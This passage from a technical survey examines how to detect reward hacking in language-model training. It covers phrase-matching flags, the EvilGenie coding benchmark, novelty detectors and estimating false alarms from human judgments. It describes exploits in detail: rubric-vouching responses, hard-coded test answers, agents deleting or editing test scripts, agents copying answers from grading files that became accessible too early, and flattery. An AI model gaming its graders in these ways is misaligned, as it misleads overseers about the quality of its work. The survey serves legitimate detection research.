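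The team's rule searched for keywords and phrases in which a response mentioned the rubric or vouched for its own correctness, structure, length or numerical content. The same judge then regraded the flagged responses under stricter instructions. It could not give credit for a mere claim of correctness or compliance, and it had to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. Unflagged responses kept their original scores.

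| After 600 steps of reinforcement learning | SFT recipe | Distillation recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged by phrase matching | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Average score before regrading | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Average score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

For the SFT recipe, the rule flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses. The judge's stricter grading caused nearly all of the drop in the average, lowering it to 0.422, and the quotation check caused the rest.

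Regrading is useful because a matched phrase isn't enough to tell how much of the answer is missing. Dividing each recipe's overall fall by its share of flagged responses gives an average loss of about 0.57 per flagged response for the SFT recipe and roughly 0.3 for the distillation recipe. Even if every unflagged SFT response had a perfect score, the flagged ones must still have averaged at least 0.21 after regrading, so they weren't all empty. Setting their reward to zero would have removed credit for real content, which regrading can preserve.

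The two steps also restore differences that the original reward had lost. For 41.2% of the prompts in the SFT run, all eight sampled responses received full marks, so the training algorithm could not use the rubric score to rank them. Regrading can separate an answer that includes a derivation from one where the derivation is claimed but missing. Because the judge rereads only the flagged responses, it has little extra work when flags are rare.

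However, regrading can't recover exploits that the phrase list misses, and stricter instructions might also lower the scores of honest answers. Regrading a random sample of unflagged responses would help measure both problems. The regrading method matters too. On a separate set of science questions, GPT-4o-mini graded every response and could withdraw credit only if it was highly confident that the response was gaming the rubric. The gap between the two recipes was far smaller there, with scores of 0.815 and 0.829 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Differences in the judge, the questions and possibly the checkpoints may contribute to the smaller gap.

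### Edited tests and hidden tests in *EvilGenie*

Rules for code can compare files and run programs, so they depend less on wording. *EvilGenie* (revised May 2026) gave 154 hard contest problems to the coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Claude Code (Anthropic) and Gemini CLI (Google). Each agent worked in a folder that contained the visible test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit both. The benchmark held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

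Only Gemini changed the test files. According to the paper's main text, it deleted the test script in six cases and its program was correct in each, but an appendix counts five deletions and one edit. It deleted the files after passing the tests, apparently as routine cleanup. The edit removed a time limit, so the benchmark classifies it as reward hacking even though the submitted program also passed the original tests.

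A rule against editing tests therefore flagged six cases, none of which was an exploit if that means reward for a wrong program. By the benchmark's own labels, one of the six was. Deleting tests is still unwelcome, and a developer may want to know about it. But running the untouched original tests in a separate folder prevents such edits from earning any reward, without penalizing the correct programs.

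The results for hidden tests depend even more on the definition. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, for example tests that accepted only one of several valid answers. For the other 145, converting the published percentages into counts gives the following programs that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test:

| Type of program | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Total |
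|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward hacking, such as hard-coded answers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A heuristic solution works on many inputs without solving the general problem. One program, for example, searched exhaustively on small inputs and printed 0 for large ones. The rule's precision was 2/9 (22%) if heuristics don't count as exploits and 5/9 (56%) if they do. Including the nine faulty problems adds five more cases of hard-coding and raises these figures to 7/14 (50%) and 10/14 (71%).

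Precision was low mainly because exploits were rare. About 258 honest programs passed both sets of tests, so the four false alarms were a false positive rate of only 1.5%. The rule also missed three heuristic solutions by Claude Code, which passed the hidden tests because those tests covered too few kinds of input.

*EvilGenie* also tried language models as judges. Each judge received the problem and the final program, then classified the program as reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. The table shows the errors of five of the seven judges on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code.

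| Judge | False alarms, sound tests | Misses, sound tests | False alarms, faulty tests | Misses, faulty tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5 flagged 12 programs, three of them wrongly, for a precision of 75%. In two of the false alarms, the program calculated the right answer and then hard-coded the number of decimal places the tests required. Both exploits it missed involved a problem with an incorrect expected answer. GPT-5 didn't receive the test cases, so special code written to match that answer could have looked like an honest mistake.

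Human reviewers read the programs that at least one detector had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so the judges may have missed more than the table shows. Contest programs are also short, and *EvilGenie* cites earlier work in which judges did substantially worse on changes to larger software projects.

A second step is especially important when exploits are rare. Accio Team's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) describes an audit of 4,352 records of an agent's work on office tasks. Fixed rules screened the records for signs such as tampering or an unusually high reward for little work. The full records were then reviewed, and every suspicious case was reviewed a second time. The team confirmed an exploit only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation.

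The audit confirmed four exploits, all from repeated attempts at one faulty task. Even if a rule caught all four, a 1% false positive rate would produce about 43 false alarms and a precision below 9%.

### Exploits that the rules miss

Rules work best on exploits that developers have already seen and can describe in terms of words, counts or files. They take little compute, and each flag comes with evidence, such as the matched phrase or the changed line, that a reviewer can check in seconds.

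A small change in training can make a rule obsolete. Wang and colleagues repeated the SFT recipe but asked the teacher for a complete answer without telling it to maximize its score. The resulting policy learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote instructions to discuss performance and provide a quantitative example, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30. The team wrote a new rule that flagged any response with at least five bullet points starting with a word such as "Discuss" or "Provide".

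After 896 steps, the new rule flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Wang and colleagues warn that the rule can also flag valid procedural advice. A user who asks how to prepare a presentation might well want a list that begins with "Provide".

Other faults, such as vagueness, are harder to detect by counting. A vague answer can have a normal length, varied wording and no stock phrases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs in which one answer was deliberately vague, mentioning many topics without explaining any of them. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trained a medical model whose answers averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model, but cautions that shorter answers don't rule out shortcuts. Removing a visible fault can also coincide with a new one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*,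 Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty shortened answers but left the policy overconfident and less accurate.

When an agent uses tools, its final output may contain no trace of the exploit. During training, Accio Team's agents sometimes recovered answers from grading files that had become accessible too early, or found the source dataset and its reference answers in public repositories. A copied answer can be correct, concise and well formatted, so a rule has to examine the agent's actions to catch it.

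## Why new and exploitative responses look alike

Likelihood, feature distance and prediction error measure how unusual a response is, whereas a written rule describes a particular fault. A developer who uses these measures to flag exploits assumes that unusual high-scoring responses are probably exploits. Successful training undermines this assumption because it makes the policy's good responses unusual too.

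Training can make a response many times more common only if it was rare before. A response that the reference model gives half the time can at most double in frequency, while one that it gives 2% of the time can become up to 50 times as common. The responses whose frequency grows by the largest factor are therefore high-scoring ones that the reference model rarely gave.

Genuine improvements are responses that the reference model rarely writes but the reward model scores highly. If the reference model already wrote excellent answers most of the time, training would have little to add. Many exploits are also rare and highly scored, because a reward model's largest errors can be on rare kinds of response.

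A detector fitted only to reference responses measures how far a response is from them, not whether it is better or worse. Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean 0 and variance 1 among reference responses. Responses at (4, 0) and (0, 4) have the same Mahalanobis distance and the same p-value, 0.0003, so a detector with a threshold of 0.01 flags both. The first feature might measure repetition and the second accuracy, but the reference responses alone don't show that people want less repetition and more accuracy.

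### A tie between a good response and an exploit

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small numerical example of a policy learning an exploit. A model has three possible outputs, each with a true quality $q$ and a score $s$ on some spurious feature. The proxy reward is

$$r = 0.6\,q + 0.4\,s$$

The first two outputs each have a reference probability of 0.49, and the third has 0.02. The reward looks reliable on samples from the reference model, where its correlation with quality is about 0.88. But the third output has the lowest quality and the highest reward. As the KL penalty weakens, the optimal policy shifts all its probability to that output, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

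The table now includes a fourth output that is just as rare and gets the same reward, but deserves it. The last column shows the optimal policy when the KL penalty coefficient, $\beta$, is 0.005.

| Output | Reference probability | Quality $q$ | Spurious score $s$ | Proxy reward | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
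| 3 (exploit) | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 4 (improvement) | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Any flag that depends only on rarity and reward is a function $f(\pi_{\text{ref}}, r)$. Its value is $f(0.02, 0.64)$ for both outputs 3 and 4, so it flags both or neither, whatever the formula or threshold. Flagging at random doesn't help, since both outputs then have the same chance of being flagged. The log ratio is also the same for both, because at the optimum it depends only on the reward.

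A flag based on rarity and reward could still be useful. With a very weak KL penalty, the policy would choose outputs 3 and 4 half the time each, for an average quality of 0.7. Discarding both would leave it with output 1, the best of the common outputs, and raise quality to 0.9. Discarding only the exploit would raise quality to 1.0, but the flag can't single out the exploit.

Real responses rarely tie exactly, but average rewards can be close, as they were for the exploits and genuine responses that Beigi and colleagues compared. Distance helps to separate exploits from improvements if exploits are usually farther from the reference responses. Miao and colleagues' plots suggest this was true of the repetitive and off-topic exploits they studied. The example shows only that exploits need not be farther away.

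### Exploits that are already familiar

Whether a response is new and whether it is an exploit are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

| | Genuinely good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." | An answer about exercise that opens "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and goes on praising the question |
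| **New** | The rewritten matrix program from *CUDA-L1* that ran 64 times faster | The garbled summary of the gymnastics post |

The rows are based on judgment, since nobody ran a novelty detector on these four responses. A detector that sorted them the same way would flag the bottom row and pass the top one, so it would catch the garbled summary but also penalize the faster program and miss the flattery.

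The two exercise answers come from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who chose to study flattery, padding, lists, jargon and vagueness because language models often write that way. A reference model would probably score such text as ordinary. Language-model judges preferred the flattering answer in a pair roughly 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Reward models ranked more than half of the jargon pairs differently from people. Across all five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

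Preference data can teach a reward model these habits. In the training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model can exaggerate such a slight tendency, as it can with length. In the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Retraining reward models on pairs with the flawed answer marked as worse reduced the overall conflict rate, but only to 32.5%.

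These exploits are well within the distribution of ordinary responses, so lowering a novelty detector's threshold is a poor way to catch them. The detector would flag many good responses before it flagged typical flattery.

### Two impossibility results

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove that an agent can't tell from observed rewards alone which high rewards are real. In their model, the agent observes a reward in each state, but a corruption function may have changed that reward. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

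The theorem concerns regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than the best agent could if it knew the true rewards. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which a true reward of $R$ becomes $1-R$ and a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards. In the four-output example, outputs 3 and 4 have true qualities of 0.4 and 1.0. In the mirror world, they have 0.6 and 0.0, and both still show a reward of 0.64. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. The true rewards of any output it picks add up to 1 across the two worlds, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Knowing how rare the outputs are doesn't help, because their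 reference probabilities are the same in both worlds.

The assumption that any corruption is possible is very strong, and Everitt and colleagues say the result isn't surprising. In practice, reward models agree with people more often than chance would predict, which rules out many of the mirror worlds.

Their next theorem shows that much of the problem remains under milder conditions. The designers may know that some states are safe, and as few as two of the other states may be corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high true rewards. Its average regret can still approach $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result covers an agent that maximizes the observed reward and, for almost any prior beliefs, one that uses Bayesian reasoning to estimate the true reward. A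 reward that is correct in almost every state can therefore still fail badly if optimization leads the agent to one of the few states where it is wrong.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, examine the detector instead of the reward. They assume that it knows the exact probability density of normal data, which no real detector does. A density is the amount of probability per unit of feature space, so it depends on how the developer chooses to measure the features. If an invertible function $f$ re-encodes a feature $x$, the new density is

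$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If a developer records its square instead, the density is 5 for a response with an original value of 0.1 and 0.56 for one with an original value of 0.9. The second response now looks less typical, with a ninth of the first's density, although the squared values contain the same information.

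Le Lan and Dinh prove that if continuous inputs have positive density throughout a convex region, some re-encoding gives every point any chosen density, as long as the chosen values vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. With two or more features, a re-encoding can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So knowing that the features follow, say, a normal distribution isn't enough to identify outliers by their density.

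An image of 15,625 pixels illustrates the problem. Nearly all the pixels are close to black, and about one in 1,000 is white. The near-black pixels are spread over a range of colors 1,000 times as large as the white pixels are, so the two groups have the same density. A density threshold therefore picks out only a particular dark gray, even though the white pixels look like the obvious outliers.

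This matters for detectors that use a reward model's features. Miao and colleagues pass those features through an extra mapping before measuring distance, and the choice of mapping affects which responses look unusual. Their experiments provide some evidence for that choice, but the distribution of SFT responses alone isn't enough to justify it.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that the proof doesn't apply directly to text, because text is discrete. Re-encoding can't change the probability of an exact string of tokens. But the developer still has to decide which strings count as the same response. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different strings with separate probabilities, which are added together if the two count as the same answer. Le Lan and Dinh cite tokenization and the choice of language as similar arbitrary decisions.

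Even a perfect anomaly detector would flag some responses that aren't exploits, because an answer much better than any the reference model usually writes is also an anomaly.

### Information that breaks the tie

A second judge can separate outputs 3 and 4 if it doesn't share the first judge's weakness. Suppose the second judge's reward is $0.6q + 0.4t$, where $t$ is a different spurious feature, and both outputs have $t=0.2$. The exploit then scores 0.32 and the improvement 0.68.

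Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that can observe a state's reward from other states, where at most $q$ states give corrupt observations. They prove that the agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, since in the second case the majority must be right. By analogy, if at most two judges can be wrong about any response, five judges are enough. Errors shared across an ensemble break this guarantee because they can make the majority wrong.

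For code, hidden tests can serve as the second judge, but they add little if another detector already catches the same cases. *EvilGenie* found that hidden tests improved detection only minimally when added to a language-model judge that was already very effective on clear cases.

The developer can also break the tie by discounting a feature that people don't care about. If the developer knows that $s$ is such a feature and can measure it, subtracting $0.4s$ from the reward leaves 0.24 for the exploit and 0.60 for the improvement. But it is hard to know which features to discount.

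Research on image classifiers shows how hard this is to learn from normal data alone. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used Mahalanobis distance to detect images unlike the ones four classifiers were trained on. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those combinations required examples of the unusual images, and the best combinations for one set made detection worse on other sets.

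Sometimes the model lacks the necessary feature. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs as unfamiliar inputs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had never required the classifier to tell cats from dogs. Similarly, a reward model whose training never required it to tell true claims from plausible false ones may have no feature that separates them.

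Examples of exploits supply some of the missing information. Le Lan and Dinh discuss detectors that divide a response's density under the normal data by its density under a second distribution representing anomalies. Re-encoding the features doesn't change this ratio, but someone has to guess what the anomalies look like. A classifier trained on normal and anomalous examples makes the same kind of comparison. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor is such a classifier. Its anomalous examples come from the Hacker, which may explain why it did little better than chance on exploits very different from those in its training.

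### Changing the form and keeping the content

An evaluator stress test edits a response and scores it again to show how much of the reward depended on a spurious feature. If removing that feature from outputs 3 and 4 changed nothing else, the exploit's reward would drop from 0.64 to 0.24, while the improvement's would drop only from 0.64 to 0.60.

To apply this to text, a developer could have a language model rewrite a high-scoring response $y$ in a plainer form $y'$, check that the content is still there, and compute

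$$\Delta = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

A response would be flagged if its $\Delta$ were large compared with the drop that the same edit causes in reference responses. This requires no new human judgments, but the edit must be made carefully, because a language model asked to remove flattery may also fix grammar or drop a detail.

To limit this problem, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer twice, first to add a feature such as jargon and then to remove it. They compared the second rewrite with the first instead of the original, so any side effects of rewriting were likely to appear in both versions.

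People may value the form that an edit removes, so a large drop in reward doesn't prove that the response was an exploit. Reward models preferred the structured version, such as a list, in 89.5% of pairs, and people mostly agreed. A stress test that turned lists into prose would therefore flag many good answers. This kind of test also works poorly for vagueness, because making a vague answer specific means adding content.

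*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that processes orders. The agent's proxy score is the share of orders marked complete among those it chose to report, and its true progress is the share of required orders entered correctly. To test for cheating, the benchmark repairs one suspected trick in the finished work and recalculates the score. Suppose the agent has correctly entered five of ten required orders.

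| What the agent did with the other five orders | Proxy score | True progress | Proxy score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left them out of the report | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marked them complete without supporting entries | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entered wrong quantities | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The numbers in this table are invented, but the benchmark includes three scripted episodes that also have identical proxy scores and true progress. Even someone who knew the true progress couldn't tell such episodes apart without the repair. If the score falls after the repair, the agent was getting credit for the trick.

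The benchmark counts the third case as an ordinary failure, but that case's score is still too high, and the repair doesn't reveal this. The repairs also cover only tricks the designers anticipated.

Detection rates for stress tests are hard to find, and figures for other detectors can be mistaken for them. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reported a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 expert-labeled episodes, in settings such as Atari games and simulated robots. A later version of the paper presents evaluator stress tests, but these figures come from six detectors in the earlier version, none of which edits a response and scores it again.

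Two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, so they need information that a label-free flag doesn't have. Others look for unusual action sequences or extreme scores, and could mistake a real breakthrough for an exploit. Shihab and colleagues also chose the detection thresholds by cross-validation on the expert labels. The figures therefore don't measure how often a stress test would wrongly flag good writing.

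## Measuring false alarms against gold preferences

To find out how often a flag is wrong, people have to judge a sample of the policy's own responses, including some the detector didn't flag.

### Testing a flag

A basic test has five steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy, one per prompt, because responses to the same prompt tend to share faults.
2. Keep the responses that score above the reference model's average for the same prompt.
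3. Run the detector, then draw one random sample from the flagged responses and another from the unflagged ones.
4. Show raters each response beside a typical reference-model answer, in random order. Don't reveal which model wrote which answer or whether the response has a flag, and let raters call a tie.
5. Count the response as an exploit if raters prefer the reference answer, and as genuinely good if they prefer the policy's. Report ties separately.

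The comparison works because the proxy reward ranks the policy's response above the typical reference answer, so a rater who prefers the reference answer contradicts the reward. But the test is coarse, because a response that is only slightly better than the reference answer counts as good even if the proxy reward greatly overrates it.

Suppose the detector flags $N_F$ of the high-scoring responses and leaves $N_U$ unflagged. If exploits make up a share $a$ of the judged flagged responses and a share $c$ of the judged unflagged ones, the estimates are

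$$\text{precision}=a,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{aN_F}{aN_F+cN_U},\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{(1-a)N_F}{(1-a)N_F+(1-c)N_U}$$

A developer who reviews only flagged responses learns $a$ but not $c$. Suppose a detector flags 875 responses, of which 400 are exploits, and leaves 9,125 unflagged. If none of the unflagged responses are exploits, recall is 100%. If a tenth of them are, recall is 30%. The false positive rate is similar in both cases (4.9% and 5.5%), so reviewing only flagged responses can give a reasonable estimate of that rate while leaving recall unknown. *EvilGenie*, whose reviewers concentrated on flagged programs, therefore reports its exploit count as a lower bound.

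### Precision and the base rate

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of high-scoring responses that are exploits. If 5% of 10,000 high-scoring responses are exploits, a detector with a recall of 80% catches 400 of the 500. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 475 of the 9,500 good responses, so its precision is 400/875, or 46%. With a false positive rate of 20%, it flags 1,900 good responses and its precision falls to 17%.

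The same detector looks very different at other base rates:

| Exploits among high-scoring responses | Precision with a 5% false positive rate | Precision with a 20% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 4% |
| 5% | 46% | 17% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 65% | 97% | 88% |

Evidence from rubric-based training makes the last row more plausible. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured how often a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected the credit a policy had newly gained on rubric criteria. With a weak judge supplying the reward, the rejected share grew during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. These are shares of individual criteria, not whole responses, but they show how much a base rate can depend on the reward and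 the stage of training.

A precision measured at one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same. A detector with high precision can also flag many good responses. In the bottom right cell of the table, 88% of flags are correct, yet the detector flags a fifth of the good responses. If the developer discards everything flagged, training loses that fifth at a stage when there are few good responses.

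### How many responses to judge

For a share near $p$, the number of judgments that gives a 95% margin of error of $E$ is approximately

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

Estimating a precision near 80% to within 5 percentage points requires about 246 flagged responses with clear verdicts ($1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 / 0.05^2$). If raters call a tie on a third of the pairs and the developer sets those aside, the test needs about 369 pairs. A margin of 10 points requires only 62 clear verdicts.

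The same effort gives much less information about recall. For example, raters might judge 246 of the 875 flagged responses and 246 of the 9,125 unflagged ones, and find 112 exploits in the first sample and three in the second.

| Measure | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 46% | 39–52% |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 4.4–5.6% |
| Recall | 78% | 55–95% |

The interval for recall is wide because the estimate depends on three responses, each representing 37 others. If raters judged 1,000 unflagged responses and found 11 exploits, the interval would shrink to about 69–89%. Developers can find missed exploits faster by sampling more heavily just below the detector's threshold, as long as they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

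A count of zero false alarms also needs a confidence interval. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that a detector called Jev raised no false alarms on 50 honest episodes from a test of rubric tampering. A detector with a true false positive rate of 5.8% would also raise none about one time in 20. At the 5% base rate in the earlier example, more than half of that detector's flags would be false alarms.

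### Human judgments of Adv-RM's flagged responses

Bukharin and colleagues had four annotators check the output of Adv-RM, which trains a policy to find responses that one reward model scores high and another scores low. The annotators compared about 50 pairs of responses for each method and reward model, without knowing which method had produced each response. They could mark two responses as similar in quality. The team also had two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, make the same kind of comparison on 128 prompts.

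A response counts as a failure in the table if the reward model under attack preferred it to an ordinary response but the judge preferred the ordinary one. The over-optimized policies were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning well past its best point.

| Reward model | Source of responses | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
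| | Over-optimized policy | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| | Over-optimized policy | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| | Over-optimized policy | 18% | 23% | 19% |

Each human result on Adv-RM is based on about 50 pairs, which gives 95% intervals of roughly 93–100%, 73–93% and 68–90%. Even the lower limits are far above the 18–24% for the over-optimized policies, so the method finds real failures in large reward models that score well on standard tests.

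These percentages come from a deliberate search for failures. They don't apply when a developer uses the same flag on an ordinary policy, because most of that policy's responses aren't failures.

In the team's experiment with a reward model as the gold standard, the final filter on z-scores raised the share of failures from about 73% to 93%. This multiplied the odds of a failure by 4.8, from 2.7:1 to about 13:1, which gives a rough idea of what the flag itself adds. The factor equals the flag's recall divided by its false positive rate, so a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 17%, for example, would be consistent with it.

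If the factor were the same for an ordinary policy, a base rate of 5% would give a precision of only 20%. A base rate of 20%, close to what people found for the over-optimized policies, would give 54%. The factor might well differ, since an ordinary policy's exploits and good responses both differ from the attacker's. But the calculation shows how much of the 93% was due to the attacking policy.

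A simple, direct way to measure false alarms would be to apply the flag to an ordinary policy's high-scoring responses and have people judge samples from both sides of the threshold. The 18–24% figures can't replace this measurement because they describe the over-optimized policies' output as a whole, not just the responses the flag picks out.

### How the choice of gold changes the result

For the 70-billion-parameter reward model, 83% of Adv-RM's responses were failures according to people, 71% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 24% according to Llama 405B. A developer who took Llama 405B's judgments as gold would conclude that about three-quarters of the flags were false alarms and might abandon a flagging method that people found mostly right.

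Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule. Bukharin and colleagues showed each pair to the language models in both orders and counted a preference only if it was the same both times, which lowers the failure count for an inconsistent judge. They also warn that adversarial responses may fool language-model judges. The attacks on this reward model put nonsense in the middle of long answers, where a judge could overlook it if it responds mostly to the fluent text around it. The reward model and Llama 405B both belong to Meta's Llama 3.1 family, so they may also share weaknesses, although the experiment didn't test this.

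Language models can err in the other direction too. As a comparison, Bukharin and colleagues attacked the Skywork model by replacing words in ordinary responses with synonyms. DeepSeek-R1 judged that the Skywork model failed on 56% of these attacks, compared with 20% according to people and 2% according to Llama 405B. If DeepSeek-R1 were the gold standard, a detector that flags slightly awkward wording would therefore look much more precise than if people were.

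Judges sometimes disagree because they use different criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, strong judges who followed a rubric preferred the trained policy's responses to the base model's. Judges without the rubric preferred the base model's responses on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of them would therefore count as improvements if judged with the rubric but as exploits if judged without it.

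Training can also produce responses that fool the gold judge, which makes correct flags look like false alarms. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which policies exploited judges that didn't reason before answering, whatever the judges' size. Policies trained against reasoning judges learned to fool the separate gold judge as well, and one reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

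The gold standard also has to be independent of the flag. If a developer flags responses that a second reward model scores low, then uses the same model as the judge, nearly every flag will look correct. Shihab and colleagues had no expert labels for 13,091 episodes, so they labeled each of these an exploit if at least three of their six detectors agreed. They acknowledged that this was circular and calculated precision and recall only on the expert-labeled episodes. GPT-4's labels in the InfoRM experiments aren't circular, but they cover only the three faults listed in its prompt.

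### Ties and rater errors

Human judgments are the natural gold standard for human preferences, but people often disagree. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 response pairs, which is above the usual range. The same person may also give a different answer later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rate was 74% when they had first rated one response much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better.

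Many of the unstable verdicts probably concern pairs of similar quality, which is a reason to allow ties. But then the developer has to decide what a tie means. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a small blind comparison of a trained policy with its base model:

| Majority verdict | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy better | 50.7% | 63.3% |
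| Tie | 40.6% | 23.3% |
| Base model better | 8.7% | 13.3% |

By the human verdicts, 8.7% of the trained policy's responses are exploits if an exploit must be worse than the base model's answer, and 49.3% are if it only has to be no better. A response that earns a higher reward without being better fits the definition of an exploit, but penalizing it does much less good than penalizing a response that is worse. Researchers should therefore report a test's results under both criteria.

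Rater errors distort the estimate of recall the most. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each rater independently gets 11% of them wrong, which would make two raters agree about 80% of the time. In the earlier example with 10,000 responses and a 5% false positive rate, 100 exploits are among the 9,125 unflagged responses. A single rater who read all the unflagged responses would correctly identify 89 of the exploits but also mark 993 good responses as exploits. The estimated recall would be 27%, when the true recall is 80%.

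The estimated false positive rate would be 5.5%, close to the true 5%. Estimated precision would also be close to the true value, but only because precision is near 50% in this example. A true precision of 80% would appear as 73%. A second group of raters can make the recall estimate usable by rechecking every unflagged response that the first group marked as an exploit. If the second group had the same error rate and its errors were independent of the first group's, one recheck would reduce the 993 mistakes to about 109.

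Language models agree with one another more often than people do, on over 90% of pairs in *TaP*. Agreement doesn't make them more accurate, because judges with the same bias will agree. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes, and finds that combining judges into a jury preserves the doubts they share. Judges that all favor long answers will unanimously approve padding, and a reward model with the same bias will have given it a high score. The test then counts a flag on that padding as a false alarm, and counts the padding as a good response if the detector misses it.

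### Correcting a model judge

Human judgments can also be used to correct a model judge instead of replacing it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from medical testing. Let $q_1$ be the share of true exploits that the judge recognizes and $q_0$ the share of good responses that it clears. If the judge calls a share $\hat p$ of the flagged responses exploits, the corrected precision is

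$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

For example, suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of exploits and 70% of good responses. If it labels 60% of flagged responses as exploits, the corrected precision is $(0.6+0.7-1)/(0.9+0.7-1)$, or 50%.

People have to label some responses to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$, and a mediocre judge may not be worth the effort. With 100 labeled exploits and 100 labeled good responses, the corrected precision in this example has a margin of error of about 9 points, even if the judge rates an unlimited number of flagged responses. Having people label 200 flagged responses directly would give a margin of 7 points. If the judge got 95% of both kinds right, the corrected precision's margin would fall to about 3 points, making the judge worth using.

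The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the labeled responses and the new ones. If the human verdicts in the Adv-RM results are correct, Llama 405B detected nearly all the failures of the Skywork reward model but at most about 29% of those of the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model (24% out of 83%). A correction based on the Skywork responses would have been useless for the Nemotron ones.

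The judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the formula's denominator, $q_0+q_1-1$, which is zero for a judge that does no better than chance. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the denominator was 0.38 for those by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those by Gemma 3. Dividing by a number that small greatly magnifies any error in the estimates.

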